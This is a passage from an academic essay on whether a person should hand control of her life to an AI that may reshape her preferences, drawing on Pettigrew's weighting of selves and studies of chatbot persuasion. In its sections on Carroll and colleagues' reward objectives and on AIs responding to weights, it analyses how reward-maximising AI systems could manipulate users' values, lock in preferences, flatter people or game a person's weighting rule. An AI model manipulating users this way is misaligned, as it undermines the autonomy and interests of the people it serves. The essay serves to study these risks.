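Experiments on moral judgement measure something closer to values. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job, and rated how immoral the behaviour was from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, a chatbot spent five minutes trying to change the participant's mind, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After the other four, a chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

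When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings after neutral conversations hardly changed. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. It is safer to say only that the effects didn't fade, which still differs from the opinion studies, although two weeks is much shorter than ten months.

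The size of the effect is uncertain. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people give them a second time. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, because the ratings before them already averaged about 5.5. But Teng and colleagues report a further analysis that ruled this explanation out. The sample was also small, with only 26 people in the comparison that covered strictness.

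The title claims more about moral values than the measurements support. Someone may decide that the manager's behaviour was less bad than they thought, perhaps because the chatbot suggested an innocent explanation, and still care just as much about fairness. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was also weak and inconsistent. If five minutes of conversation had changed what people fundamentally cared about, their views on punishment would probably have changed too.

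### Felt connection to a future self

AI might also affect Mara's decision by changing how much weight she gives each of her selves. She could give a later self more weight the more closely connected it is to her present self, which is one of the approaches Pettigrew allows. Psychologists measure a similar connection, called future self-continuity, which is how connected people feel to the person they will become. Their questionnaires ask people how similar they feel to their future self, how vividly they can picture that self and how positively they regard it.

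Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024), in *Future You*, built a chatbot that played the user at age 60. Users described their lives and goals and uploaded a photograph, which the system aged. A language model then invented memories for the older self. In an experiment with 344 people aged 18 to 30, one group talked to this character for between 10 and 30 minutes. Another group only filled in the questionnaire about their lives, a third talked to an ordinary chatbot, and a fourth did neither. These were the average changes on 7-point scales:

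| Group | Overall continuity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to future self | +0.42 | +0.58 |
| Questionnaire only | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Ordinary chatbot | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Neither | 0.00 | −0.06 |

About half of the rise in overall continuity might therefore have come from thinking about one's life for the questionnaire, but most of the rise in similarity seems to have come from the conversation.

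A later experiment confirmed only part of this. Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, assigned 92 people either to talk to an AI version of their future self, by text, by voice or through a moving avatar, or to have a neutral conversation. All three versions raised overall continuity by 0.60 to 0.76 points more than the neutral conversation did. The clearest gains were in how vividly people could picture their future selves. Their sense of similarity to those selves did not rise significantly more than in the neutral group, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both teams took their measurements straight after the conversation, so neither experiment shows whether the feeling lasts.

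Even changes this small, from a single conversation, could reverse Mara's decision about delegating without changing anything about either life. In an earlier example she had four later selves and gave each of them half the weight of the self before it, which made delegating worth 5.87 when *k* was 10. Suppose she chose one half because she scored her felt continuity at 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. A rise of 0.42 is 7% of the scale's range, so each later self would get 57% of the weight of the one before. Delegating would then be worth 6.34, and she should do it. If she subtracted the 0.22 that the questionnaire produced by itself, delegating would still be worth about 6.10.

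The mistake in this example is to treat a feeling as a measure of connectedness, which depends on how much two selves share. The character in the 2024 experiment seemed similar to the user partly because its designers wanted it to. They had it use phrases like "when I was your age" and point out that its past goals matched the user's present ones. They also described it to the language model as successful in the user's chosen career. An AI steering Mara toward delegating could just as easily show her a contented later self who was glad she had delegated. She might feel closer to that character but would learn very little about the person she would become.

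### What the evidence implies for *k*

Suppose Mara's utilities run from 0 for the worst life she is considering to 10 for the best, and the AI could shift her view of the delegated life as far as the AI systems in the persuasion experiments shifted opinions. A shift of 12.9 points out of 100 would raise *k* from 2 to about 3.3, and by the follow-up it would fall back to about 2.2. The largest change in the moral judgement study, about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 9, would raise *k* to about 3.9. All these values are below 6, so Mara should keep control however she divides the weights. These conversions are crude because an opinion rating is not a utility, but they show how far the measured effects are from a *k* of 10.

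The effects might add up over many conversations. If each one left a permanent shift of 1.9 points, 22 of them would take *k* past 6 and 43 would take it past 10. Mara could have that many in six weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation as a question for future research. The eight-week experiment is evidence against rapid accumulation, since weeks of covert argument had so little effect, but in that experiment the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up.

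Longer studies have mostly measured things other than preferences. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research on people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time talking to it were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more emotionally, though loneliness may have led people to use it more. Dependence could make it harder for Mara to leave the AI, but it is not the same as valuing the life the AI provides. The paper also describes a study that followed 28 new users of the companion chatbot Replika for 12 weeks. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of research on extended use of AI, controlled trials typically last only weeks.

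No study has followed people through years of life under delegation. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the AI which way to push, so the results don't show what an AI would do if told only to keep Mara satisfied. Participants in all of these experiments also went home to the same jobs, friends and routines. Delegation would change those too, so the police recruits and migrants may be a better guide to *k* than people who argued with a chatbot. Their experience suggests that Mara's values would shift towards her new life, but it doesn't show how far.

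Mara can put this uncertainty into the formula as a credence. Suppose she thinks *k* will be either 4, a little above what the experiments suggest, or 14, if years of delegation change her far more than any experiment has changed people. With equal weights, delegating is worth 3 if *k* is 4 and 8 if *k* is 14. Delegating beats keeping control only if her credence in 14 is above 0.6, and none of these studies justifies that much confidence.

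## What does an AI do when it is told to serve changing preferences?

Mara's AI might change her preferences without being told to. If its task was to satisfy them and its actions could alter them, altering them might be the easiest way to succeed. Whether it would try to raise *k* depends on what its designers meant by "her preferences", since she will have different ones at different times.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by the computer scientist Micah Carroll and four colleagues, compares eight possible meanings of serving changing preferences. The argument is mathematical and uses invented examples, so it can show which behaviour an objective rewards, but not how often real systems behave that way.

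### A model in which the person can change

Engineers often model an AI's task as a series of steps. At each step the AI acts, the world changes, and a reward function scores the result by what the person wants. A policy is a plan for how to act in every situation. The best policy has the highest expected total score over the planning horizon, which is the number of steps the AI plans for. In the usual model, the reward function never changes.

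Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences can change in response to the AI's actions. At each step the person has a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they would score the AI's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function.

A cognitive state is like one of Pettigrew's selves, except that the person's beliefs at the time also affect its scores. Carroll and colleagues use whatever scores a training method would learn from the person at the time, because they doubt that any method can reliably separate values from mistakes, tiredness and temptation. If Mara's AI convinced her that it was a brilliant manager, her scores could rise even though what she cared about hadn't changed.

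### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is about Bob, who isn't a conspiracy theorist but could become one. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Each step of showing him the theories scores −100 by his original values, even if he would enjoy them by then, and +100 by a conspiracy theorist's values.

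Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Someone therefore has to decide whose values count. If one policy were best by every reward function, that decision would be unnecessary because the AI could just follow that policy.

An obvious choice is to score each step by the values Bob has at that step, which the paper calls real-time reward. The first step of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original values, and every later one scores +100. Over *H* steps the total is

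−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

That is 0 over two steps, 100 over three, and 800 over ten. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead should therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

Mara's AI could face the same calculation. Suppose that each year it can either leave part of each week open or schedule all of her time. By her present values, an open year is worth 6 and a scheduled year 2. After one scheduled year, she would value another at 10 and an open year still at 6, though an open year would restore her old values. Scheduling everything for *H* years yields 2 + 10(*H* − 1), and leaving part of each week open yields 6*H*. The difference is 4(*H* − 2), so the AI should schedule everything if it plans for more than two years.

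Bob might try to protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he scored the first step at −1,000, influencing him for ten steps would give a total reward of −100, and the AI should leave him alone. But the conspiracy theorist he might become could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Real-time reward requires both sets of scores to be on the same scale, which the model does not provide.

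Maximising real-time reward can also lead an AI to act against every set of values a person has. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing the person scores 0 by the person's original values. By the changed values, the scores are 25 and 20. Doing nothing scores higher by both sets, but over ten steps it yields only 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping yields 185. Pettigrew's formula gave a similar result when the AI made Mara more cheerful about everything. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a preference that all of a person's selves share.

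The scores alone can't show that influencing Bob is wrong. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has some energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and wants the AI to keep nudging her. Over three steps, nudging yields 100 and leaving her alone yields 30. The paper treats this case as mathematically identical to Bob's, so a rule based only on the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike, yet many people would approve of the nudges but not of the conspiracy theories.

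### Keeping the values the person started with

Designers could instead score every step by the values the person had at the start, an objective called initial reward. The AI would then leave the original Bob alone. It would also leave Mara's week open, since every scheduled year scores 2 by her present values.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI's best policy is to keep showing him the theories and, if he changes his mind, to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", adapting the term "value lock-in", which writers on advanced AI use for the values of whole societies. Asking Bob again every year might not prevent this, because if the AI had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

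A therapy chatbot might first learn what Charlie wants at a time when he approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It could then keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If Mara delegated to an AI during a bad month when she wanted to see nobody, it might still be turning her friends away years after she recovered.

Initial reward doesn't guarantee that the AI leaves the starting values in place. The paper adapts a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it unless the AI pushes him, and once he is a poet he will hate it. By his starting values, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there. As a poet, he would score each step at −10, but initial reward counts only the scores given by his starting values.

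### The other six objectives

**Final reward** scores every step by the values the person has at the end, on the theory that people judge better in hindsight. But the AI can influence what those values will be. It has an incentive to influence Bob even over a single step, because he is a conspiracy theorist by the time he gives his verdict. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that aimed at her eventual satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to improve her diet, and she would end up content.

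Another objective, natural shifts reward, uses the values the person would have had at each step without the AI. This allows for ordinary growth, so it avoids some lock-in. But it gives the AI no reason to help people improve more than they would have unaided. It also fails in Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so under this objective the AI should still push him into a life he hates.

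Designers could also keep real-time reward but forbid the AI from changing how the person's values develop. This protects both Bob and Derek. But it would also rule out a tutor who gave a pupil a love of history, and in many cases the only permitted policy may be to do almost nothing.

A myopic AI considers only the next step, so it has no reason to give up reward now to change someone's preferences for a later gain. It would still encourage Derek, and it would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already liked them. It would also be less useful, because many worthwhile things take planning.

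A privileged reward is one set of values that someone picks as correct and the AI uses throughout. It could be a set that nobody has, such as what a person would want if they knew more and thought faster. This works if the choice is right, but the model provides no way to tell which choice is right. Even with the right choice, the AI might change the person's values to bring about outcomes that are better by the chosen values, as it does with Derek's ambition.

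The last objective, ParetoUD, allows the AI to follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to have. Among those policies, the AI picks one that no other improves on by one set of values without being worse by another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor prefers either career to staying stuck, so the AI may encourage either one. But a policy is ruled out if it is worse than doing nothing according to even one set of values, so Mara's AI couldn't schedule her whole week, however much she would come to love it.

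The paper's results for Bob and Derek are as follows:

| Objective | What the AI does with Bob | What the AI does with Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial reward | Keeps him as he was at the start | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
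| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Keeps him as he is | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen values | Depends on the chosen values |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Under final reward, the AI stops pushing Derek just before the end so that he is ambitious again when he judges the outcome. The ambitious Derek approves of the years of poetry.

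Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They suspect no perfect objective exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

The two objectives that protect both men compare the AI's conduct with inaction, which the paper acknowledges can be hard to define. For a film recommender, inaction might mean showing films in a default order. If Mara's AI did nothing, her bills would go unpaid and her letters unanswered. Its designers would have to choose another standard of comparison, such as a life in which she had never delegated, and the result would depend on their choice.

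### What existing training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that the choice among these objectives often follows from when a system collects feedback. Companies don't usually make that choice deliberately. When a recommender learns to maximise clicks over many sessions, each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, which is close to real-time reward. A company would be using something like initial reward if it first learned what a user wanted and then trained a chatbot on long simulated conversations with those wants held fixed.

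Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. If each word of an answer counts as a step, this resembles final reward, because the whole answer may have influenced the person before they judge it. The paper suggests this helps explain why chatbots flatter people. If each answer counts as one step, the same training looks myopic.

Small changes in design could therefore change whose values count. A thumbs-up button after every reply would push a chatbot towards real-time reward, and a single rating at the end of the conversation would push it towards final reward. These links between design and reward depend on simplifying assumptions, including that the system can tell what cognitive state a person is in. Without those assumptions, training would blend the scores of many people in many moods into a privileged reward that nobody had chosen.

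### How far ahead the AI plans

Shortening the planning horizon can put some kinds of influence out of an AI's reach and make others not worth the initial loss. An AI that plans only two steps ahead, for example, gains nothing by influencing Bob, so a shorter horizon might seem an easy remedy.

In Mara's case, the loss depends on how long she takes to change. If she needed five scheduled years at 2 each before she came to value them at 10, scheduling everything would yield 10 + 10(*H* − 5), which is more than the 6*H* from leaving her week open only if *H* is above 10. An AI that planned one year at a time would leave her week open. One that planned for the rest of her life would schedule everything, and if the delegation is permanent, the AI's designers have an obvious reason to make it plan that far ahead.

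Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. They consider cases with two possible sets of values, no chance events and a change in values that the person can't undo. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI maximizing real-time reward should bring about the change whenever its horizon is long enough. A larger initial loss in score only means that the horizon must be longer.

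Some bad influence, however, is rewarded only over a short horizon. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, but it may not if it looks further. According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a recommender that plans further ahead might also learn to make people addicted, so changing the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

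It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last, and the company keeps retraining the predictor on the results of the site's recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that under ideal conditions this system, which seems to consider one choice at a time, will end up choosing as though it had planned the entire session.

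### The objectives as weights

Some of these objectives correspond to weights in Pettigrew's formula. Initial reward gives the present self a weight of 1 and every later self 0, which the paper compares to Parfit's present-aim view. Final reward gives the last self a weight of 1. Mara's AI would then need to satisfy only the Mara at the end of its plan, and it would have decades to shape her preferences.

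Real-time reward is harder to translate into Pettigrew's terms because his selves each judge the whole history, while under real-time reward each self judges only its own moment. The two methods can still give the same answer when all the years of a history are alike. For example, five scheduled years have an average real-time score of (2 + 4 × 10)/5 = 8.4, and Pettigrew's formula also gives 8.4 if Mara has one self per year and weights them equally.

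Pettigrew's model and real-time reward can give different answers when a self cares about a time other than its own. Parfit's young Russian nobleman wanted his land to go to the peasants decades later. His wish can still count at that point in Pettigrew's model, but not under real-time reward, which scores what happens in middle age only by the values he holds then. Likewise, Mara may care now about whether she will still have close friends at 70, but under real-time reward that concern couldn't affect how the AI treated her at 70.

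Real-time reward also makes her present objection matter less the longer she lives. Her present values determine the reward for only one year, whether the total covers five years or forty. With a fixed weight of 0.6 for her present self in Pettigrew's formula, a scheduled life would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, and the AI should leave her week open however many years are counted, provided it couldn't raise her future self's score above 10.

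Other objectives don't fit the formula, because Pettigrew counts only the selves in the history he is assessing. The natural shifts reward uses the values of selves who may never exist, since the AI's actions may lead to different selves instead. ParetoUD gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the AI did something else.

An AI has one advantage over a person applying Pettigrew's model. When Mara resets her weights at every stage, she can drift into full delegation by small steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI can commit itself to a plan if the person can't switch it off. Mara's AI could keep to the weights she chose on the day she delegated, but if she had chosen badly, she would have no way to correct them.

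### Keeping up with a person who changes

Since 2024, researchers have also worked on the reverse problem, an AI that fails to notice that someone has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants keep up with users' preferences over months of conversation. Its software generates a simulated user whose preferences change after life events, then generates the conversations. The researchers therefore know when and why each preference changed, which they couldn't with real users. They can also check whether an assistant forgot what the user had said or remembered it but failed to draw the right conclusion.

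An AI that notices a change in someone's preferences must still decide whether to follow it. Keswani and colleagues, who ran the kidney study, ask whether an AI should use people's earlier answers, their latest ones or some combination. They suggest following the later answers if people have worked out what they think, and ignoring changes that happen because people have stopped considering all the information. As before, it is hard to tell these two cases apart.

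*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what happens when an assistant lags behind its user. In the model, society keeps changing and each person gradually adapts to it, but the assistant learns from the person's past values and pulls them back towards those values. With the paper's standard settings, its formula for steady social change puts a person without this pull 20 steps behind society. A moderate pull doubles the lag to 40 steps, and one five times as strong raises it to 120.

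The person may not notice, because the assistant always stays the same distance behind them, however strong its pull. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden, extreme change in society and found that people whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted to it but kept using the assistants heavily. They connect this to Pettigrew, saying that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

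They propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever a person falls behind, and making the assistant learn faster. To do this, the assistant would have to know which values suit the society, and they simply assume that a best set exists. Pettigrew's activist, who refuses to adapt to an oppressive society, would count as badly adapted. The authors acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary, but their measure of utility doesn't include this. Their finding that a stronger pull does harm also depends on their assumption that the assistant always pulls people towards the past, whereas Mara's AI might pull her towards something new.

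### Limits on influence instead of a better objective

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will change people's preferences and try to set rules for how it may do so. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always passes its test. In their proposal, the AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

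- It must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
- The person must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when they look back at the end.
- Their preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- The AI must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, where their preferences depend on those beliefs.
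- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limits would rule out some ways of raising *k*, such as winning Mara over with false claims about how well the AI was doing. But the AI could still train her tastes without telling her anything untrue. The limit on dissatisfaction wouldn't prevent this, because that limit, like final reward, relies on the last self's judgment, and a Mara who had come to love her schedule would have no complaint.

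Most of the protection therefore has to come from the third limit, on how far Mara's preferences move. One part of it caps the gap between her preferences and the baseline at every moment. Kanwal and Tran describe this as a cap on the speed of change, but even a slow change would break the rule once the gap was large enough. A second part caps the sum of the gaps over time. If Mara's values stayed 1 point from the baseline, she would use up a total allowance of 10 in ten years, and the AI would then have to bring her back. Over a long life, these formulas would forbid almost any lasting change, including a good one. A limit on how much the gap could grow each year would match Kanwal and Tran's description better, but it would let her values move any distance if they moved slowly.

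Much also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They leave open which baseline to use, how large the allowances should be, and how to measure distance between preferences. They admit that a baseline without intervention suits some people badly, such as those with an addiction.

The fifth limit applies most directly to Mara. If the AI is unsure what she will want in twenty years, it should leave her able to decide for herself, which is hard to reconcile with permanent control over her life.

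*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should not be aligned to preferences at all, but to standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. People already hold guardians and trustees to such standards. A trustee who trained a client to love high fees would be at fault even if the client came to like paying them. There is no established role for an AI that runs someone's whole life, so people would first have to agree on how much it may change the person it serves.

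## Is the aggregation circular when the AI shapes the later selves?

If Mara decides partly by values that an AI will give her, her reasoning can seem circular. This complaint can mean four things. First, the choice changes the utilities used to assess it. Second, the AI may adjust its influence to suit Mara's weights while she adjusts her weights to suit its influence. Third, her later selves would set different weights, so she may seem to need further weights to combine the different sets. Fourth, later Mara's approval of the AI's influence would be a product of that influence. These complaints need separate answers, and some are far more serious than others.

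### The choice changes the utilities that assess it

A calculation is circular if one of its steps depends on the result of a later step. Pettigrew's formula avoids this because each state already lists the person's utilities at every time and has its own weights.

Suppose the AI might shape Mara mildly or strongly, and she thinks the two equally likely. Mild shaping would make her value the delegated life at 12, and strong shaping at 18. She discounts distant values steeply, so she gives a mildly shaped self a weight of 1/2 and a strongly shaped one 1/8:

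| State | Credence if she takes the option | Present self: value (weight) | Later self: value (weight) | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 1 | 6 (1/2) | 6 (1/2) | 6 |
| Delegate, mild shaping | 0.5 | 2 (1/2) | 12 (1/2) | 7 |
| Delegate, strong shaping | 0.5 | 2 (7/8) | 18 (1/8) | 4 |

Delegating is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5, so she should keep control. She can fill in every row before she knows what she will decide. The row for mild shaping shows what she would value if she delegated and the AI shaped her mildly, and that stays the same even if she never delegates. Choosing between two houses is similar, because the choice determines the heating bill, which is itself a reason for or against each house.

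The calculation would be circular if a later self's utility depended on the formula's verdict. Suppose later Mara would take pride in having chosen correctly, so that she would value the delegated life at 11 if the formula had recommended it and at 9 if it hadn't. With equal weights, delegating is worth 6.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second, so either verdict confirms itself. If she instead enjoyed defying the formula, the values would be reversed and neither verdict would be consistent. Mara could list both values as separate states, but she couldn't assign credences to them until she knew the verdict. Few people's happiness depends this much on what a formula recommends, and without that dependence the charge of circularity fails.

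### When the AI responds to the weights

The table also assumes that Mara's credences in mild and strong shaping don't depend on her weights, but an AI that knew her weights might respond to them. Pettigrew doesn't discuss this possibility, and the example here is invented to explore it.

Suppose Mara has to give the AI a single weight for her AI-shaped self before she knows how strongly the AI will shape her. She wants that weight to be right by her own standards, which are still 1/2 for a mildly shaped self and 1/8 for a strongly shaped one.

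One kind of AI tries to raise the total for the delegated life while saving effort. Strong shaping adds 6 to the value later Mara gives that life, which adds 3 to the total at a weight of 1/2 but only 0.75 at 1/8. If the AI counts the extra effort as a loss of 1, it will shape her strongly when the weight is high and mildly when it is low. Another kind of AI is more careful with selves who have more weight, so it does the reverse.

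| Weight Mara gives | Effort-saving AI | Careful AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Shapes strongly, so the weight should have been 1/8 | Shapes mildly, so 1/2 was right |
| 1/8 | Shapes mildly, so the weight should have been 1/2 | Shapes strongly, so 1/8 was right |

With the effort-saving AI, neither weight is right, and if Mara revised hers every year, it would alternate between 1/2 and 1/8 for as long as she lived. With the careful AI, both weights are right but lead to opposite decisions, since delegating is worth 7 at a weight of 1/2 and 4 at a weight of 1/8. Her standards don't determine which of the two she should use.

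The case with no answer arises because the AI and the weights both jump between two levels. If shaping can instead have any strength *s* from 0 (mild) to 1 (strong), and small changes in the weight produce only small changes in *s* and vice versa, then at least one consistent weight must exist. For any weight *w*, let *f*(*w*) be the weight that a later self deserves after the shaping that *w* leads to. At *w* = 0, *f*(*w*) can't be below *w*, and at *w* = 1 it can't be above it. Since *f* has no jumps, *f*(*w*) must equal *w* for some *w* from 0 to 1.

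For example, let the deserved weight fall evenly from 1/2 to 1/8 as *s* rises from 0 to 1, while *k* rises evenly from 12 to 18. Let the effort-saving AI increase *s* evenly from 0 to 1 as the weight Mara uses rises from 1/8 to 1/2. The only consistent weight is 5/16, at which the AI shapes her at half strength and *k* is 15. Delegating is then worth about 6.06, slightly more than keeping control. Mara would have to calculate this weight, because she wouldn't find it by trial and error. If she started at 0.4, she would correct it to 0.225, then back to 0.4, and keep alternating between the two.

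With a careful AI that responds just as evenly in the opposite direction, every weight from 1/8 to 1/2 is consistent. Weights above a threshold slightly over 0.3 favor delegating, and lower ones favor Mara keeping control. A proof that a consistent weight exists may therefore leave her decision completely open. The feedback is a real mutual dependence, but it involves no contradiction.

### Fixing the rule first

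Mara can give the AI her whole weighting rule instead of a single number, because Pettigrew's formula lets weights differ from state to state. Her rule sets the weight at 1/2 for mild shaping and 1/8 for strong. The process then isn't circular, because she fixes the rule first, the AI decides how to shape her, and the rule then determines the weight. An AI trying to raise the total would shape her mildly, since that gives 7 and strong shaping gives 4.

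Fixing the rule in advance also prevents a more ordinary circularity, in which someone decides first and then picks the weights to match. Burri points out that once Fernando has decided about his pension, by whatever method, he can usually describe the result as maximising his combined utility. If *k* is 10 and Mara already wants to delegate, she can write down 0.6 to get that answer.

But an AI that knows the rule can choose its influence to score well. Suppose the rule treats any value distance up to 12 as mild. The AI would then raise *k* from 12 to 14, the highest value that still gets a weight of 1/2, and delegating would be worth 8 instead of 7. A smooth rule has no cutoff, but the AI can still aim for the distance that scores best. Under the fast exponential rule tested earlier, that distance is 16, though even the best score is below 6.

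The AI could also influence the self who does the measuring. Suppose Mara used it as an ordinary assistant for a year before deciding, and by the end valued the delegated life at 5 instead of 2. A *k* of 14 would then be only 9 away from her present value, and delegating would be worth 9.5. Mara could guard against this by measuring distance from the values she held before first using the AI, if she had a reliable record of them.

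The rule constrains the AI less once Mara has delegated. She uses her weights to make one permanent decision, and if the AI then shapes her strongly, she can't reverse that decision by discovering that her later self deserved a weight of only 1/8. An AI that convinced her it would be gentle could become less gentle the following year. The rule can help her decide whether to refuse, but she has to predict how the AI will behave and can't use the rule to control its behavior afterward.

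### Choices that confirm themselves

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that settling on it shouldn't lead someone to think they should have chosen something else. Mara's single number fails a similar test with the effort-saving AI, because if she gives either number, she learns that the other was right.

Pettigrew agrees with decision theorists that unratifiable choices should be ruled out. He says his formula sometimes leads people to prefer the world they turned down, but that this alone doesn't mean it recommends unratifiable choices. Still, ratifiability is a weak reason to make a choice when an AI shapes the person who later judges it. Suppose *k* is 10 and Mara gives her later self a weight of 0.4, so delegating is worth 5.2 and she should refuse. If she delegated anyway, her AI-shaped self might give herself a weight of 0.75.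 At that weight delegating is worth 8, so she would conclude that she had been right.

Economists have modelled a similar dependence between choices and tastes. In the early 1970s Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied consumers whose tastes depend on what they consumed before. Gary Becker later modelled people who foresee how their choices will change their tastes and plan accordingly. Heifetz and Minelli (2015), in *Aspiration Traps*, think this is too much foresight to expect when people make big choices about things like education or where to live. They look instead for "self-justifying" choices, which a person wouldn't regret once their attitudes had adjusted. They prove that at least one exists if attitudes change continuously with choices and some technical conditions hold. Like the argument about Mara's weight, their proof finds a point where the two sides of the loop are consistent.

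In one of their examples, people divide their time between safe work, which always pays 1, and a risky venture, which pays 2 in good times and nothing in bad ones. A little education raises the venture's payoff in bad times to 0.1. Good and bad times are equally likely, and people without education believe this, but education makes people optimistic, so they put the chance of good times at 70%. Neither group regrets its choice, because the uneducated are too cautious for education to be worth its cost, while the educated take enough risks to benefit from it. Judged by each group's own beliefs, the uneducated have a utility of 0 and the educated 0.09, so Heifetz and Minelli call going without education an aspiration trap.

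The example shows that two choices can both be self-confirming even though one is worse, but which is worse depends on whether false optimism counts as a benefit. At the true odds, the educated group's expected utility is about −0.1, lower than the uneducated group's. Pettigrew's formula uses the present self's credences, so an AI would get no credit for making Mara overconfident.

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe something closer to Pettigrew's weights. People in their model choose worldviews, which affect how they judge their experiences. They evaluate a future outcome partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they expect to have, and a trait called mindset flexibility sets the balance. If λ is the weight on the current worldview, the outcome is worth

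λ × (utility by the current worldview) + (1 − λ) × (utility by the anticipated worldview).

With λ at 0.6 and *k* at 10, Mara would value delegation at 5.2, as she would under Pettigrew's formula with two selves.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that people in this model can't go round in circles indefinitely, abandoning one life for another and then returning to the first, even if they wrongly expect each new worldview to be their last. In the model, every worldview favours the life that goes with it, so a new life always looks worse by the current worldview. Moving can be worthwhile only if the new self will rate its life higher than the current self rates its own. The ratings therefore rise with every move, and nobody returns to a life they have left. But if an AI can push the ratings up, rising ratings don't show that Mara's life is getting better.

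The model's results for gradual change are less comforting. Suppose Mara could adopt an outlook that made her happier in either life, so that she would value independence at 8 and the delegated life at 10. With λ at 0.6, adopting this outlook and delegating at once is worth 5.2, and she should refuse. But if she adopted a little of the outlook while keeping control, she would be happier and no worse off by her current values. Bernheim and colleagues prove that, in a model with two worldviews and two actions, people in this position move step by step until they have adopted the happier worldview completely and act on it. This happens at any λ below 1, even though they foresee the whole sequence. The proof assumes that people can adopt any mixture of the two worldviews. That is hard to do alone, but an AI that ran Mara's life might be able to arrange it for her.

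### Do the weights need weights?

Mara's present weight of 0.4 and her later self's weight of 0.75 lead to opposite verdicts on whether to delegate. Pettigrew introduced weights to deal with utilities that change over time. If the weights also change, Mara may seem to need a second set of weights to combine the first, then a third to combine the second, and so on without end.

Pettigrew answers this objection with his comparison to choosing for other people, which he also uses to argue that each self may set its own weights. On this view, present Mara has to consider how her later self would value the delegated life, but not how that self would weigh everyone's values.

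The comparison is convincing when people's weights only favour themselves. Suppose a father is planning a family holiday and his daughter badly wants to go to the beach. He already takes into account how strongly she wants it. If he gave her wish extra weight because she would put herself first, he would be counting it twice. The comparison is less convincing when the weights express an opinion about fairness. If the daughter says that her sick grandmother's comfort should matter most, her father ought to listen, because she may have noticed something he missed. Later Mara might also have learned something about how a person should treat their other selves, although her opinion would be poor evidence if the AI had taught it to her.

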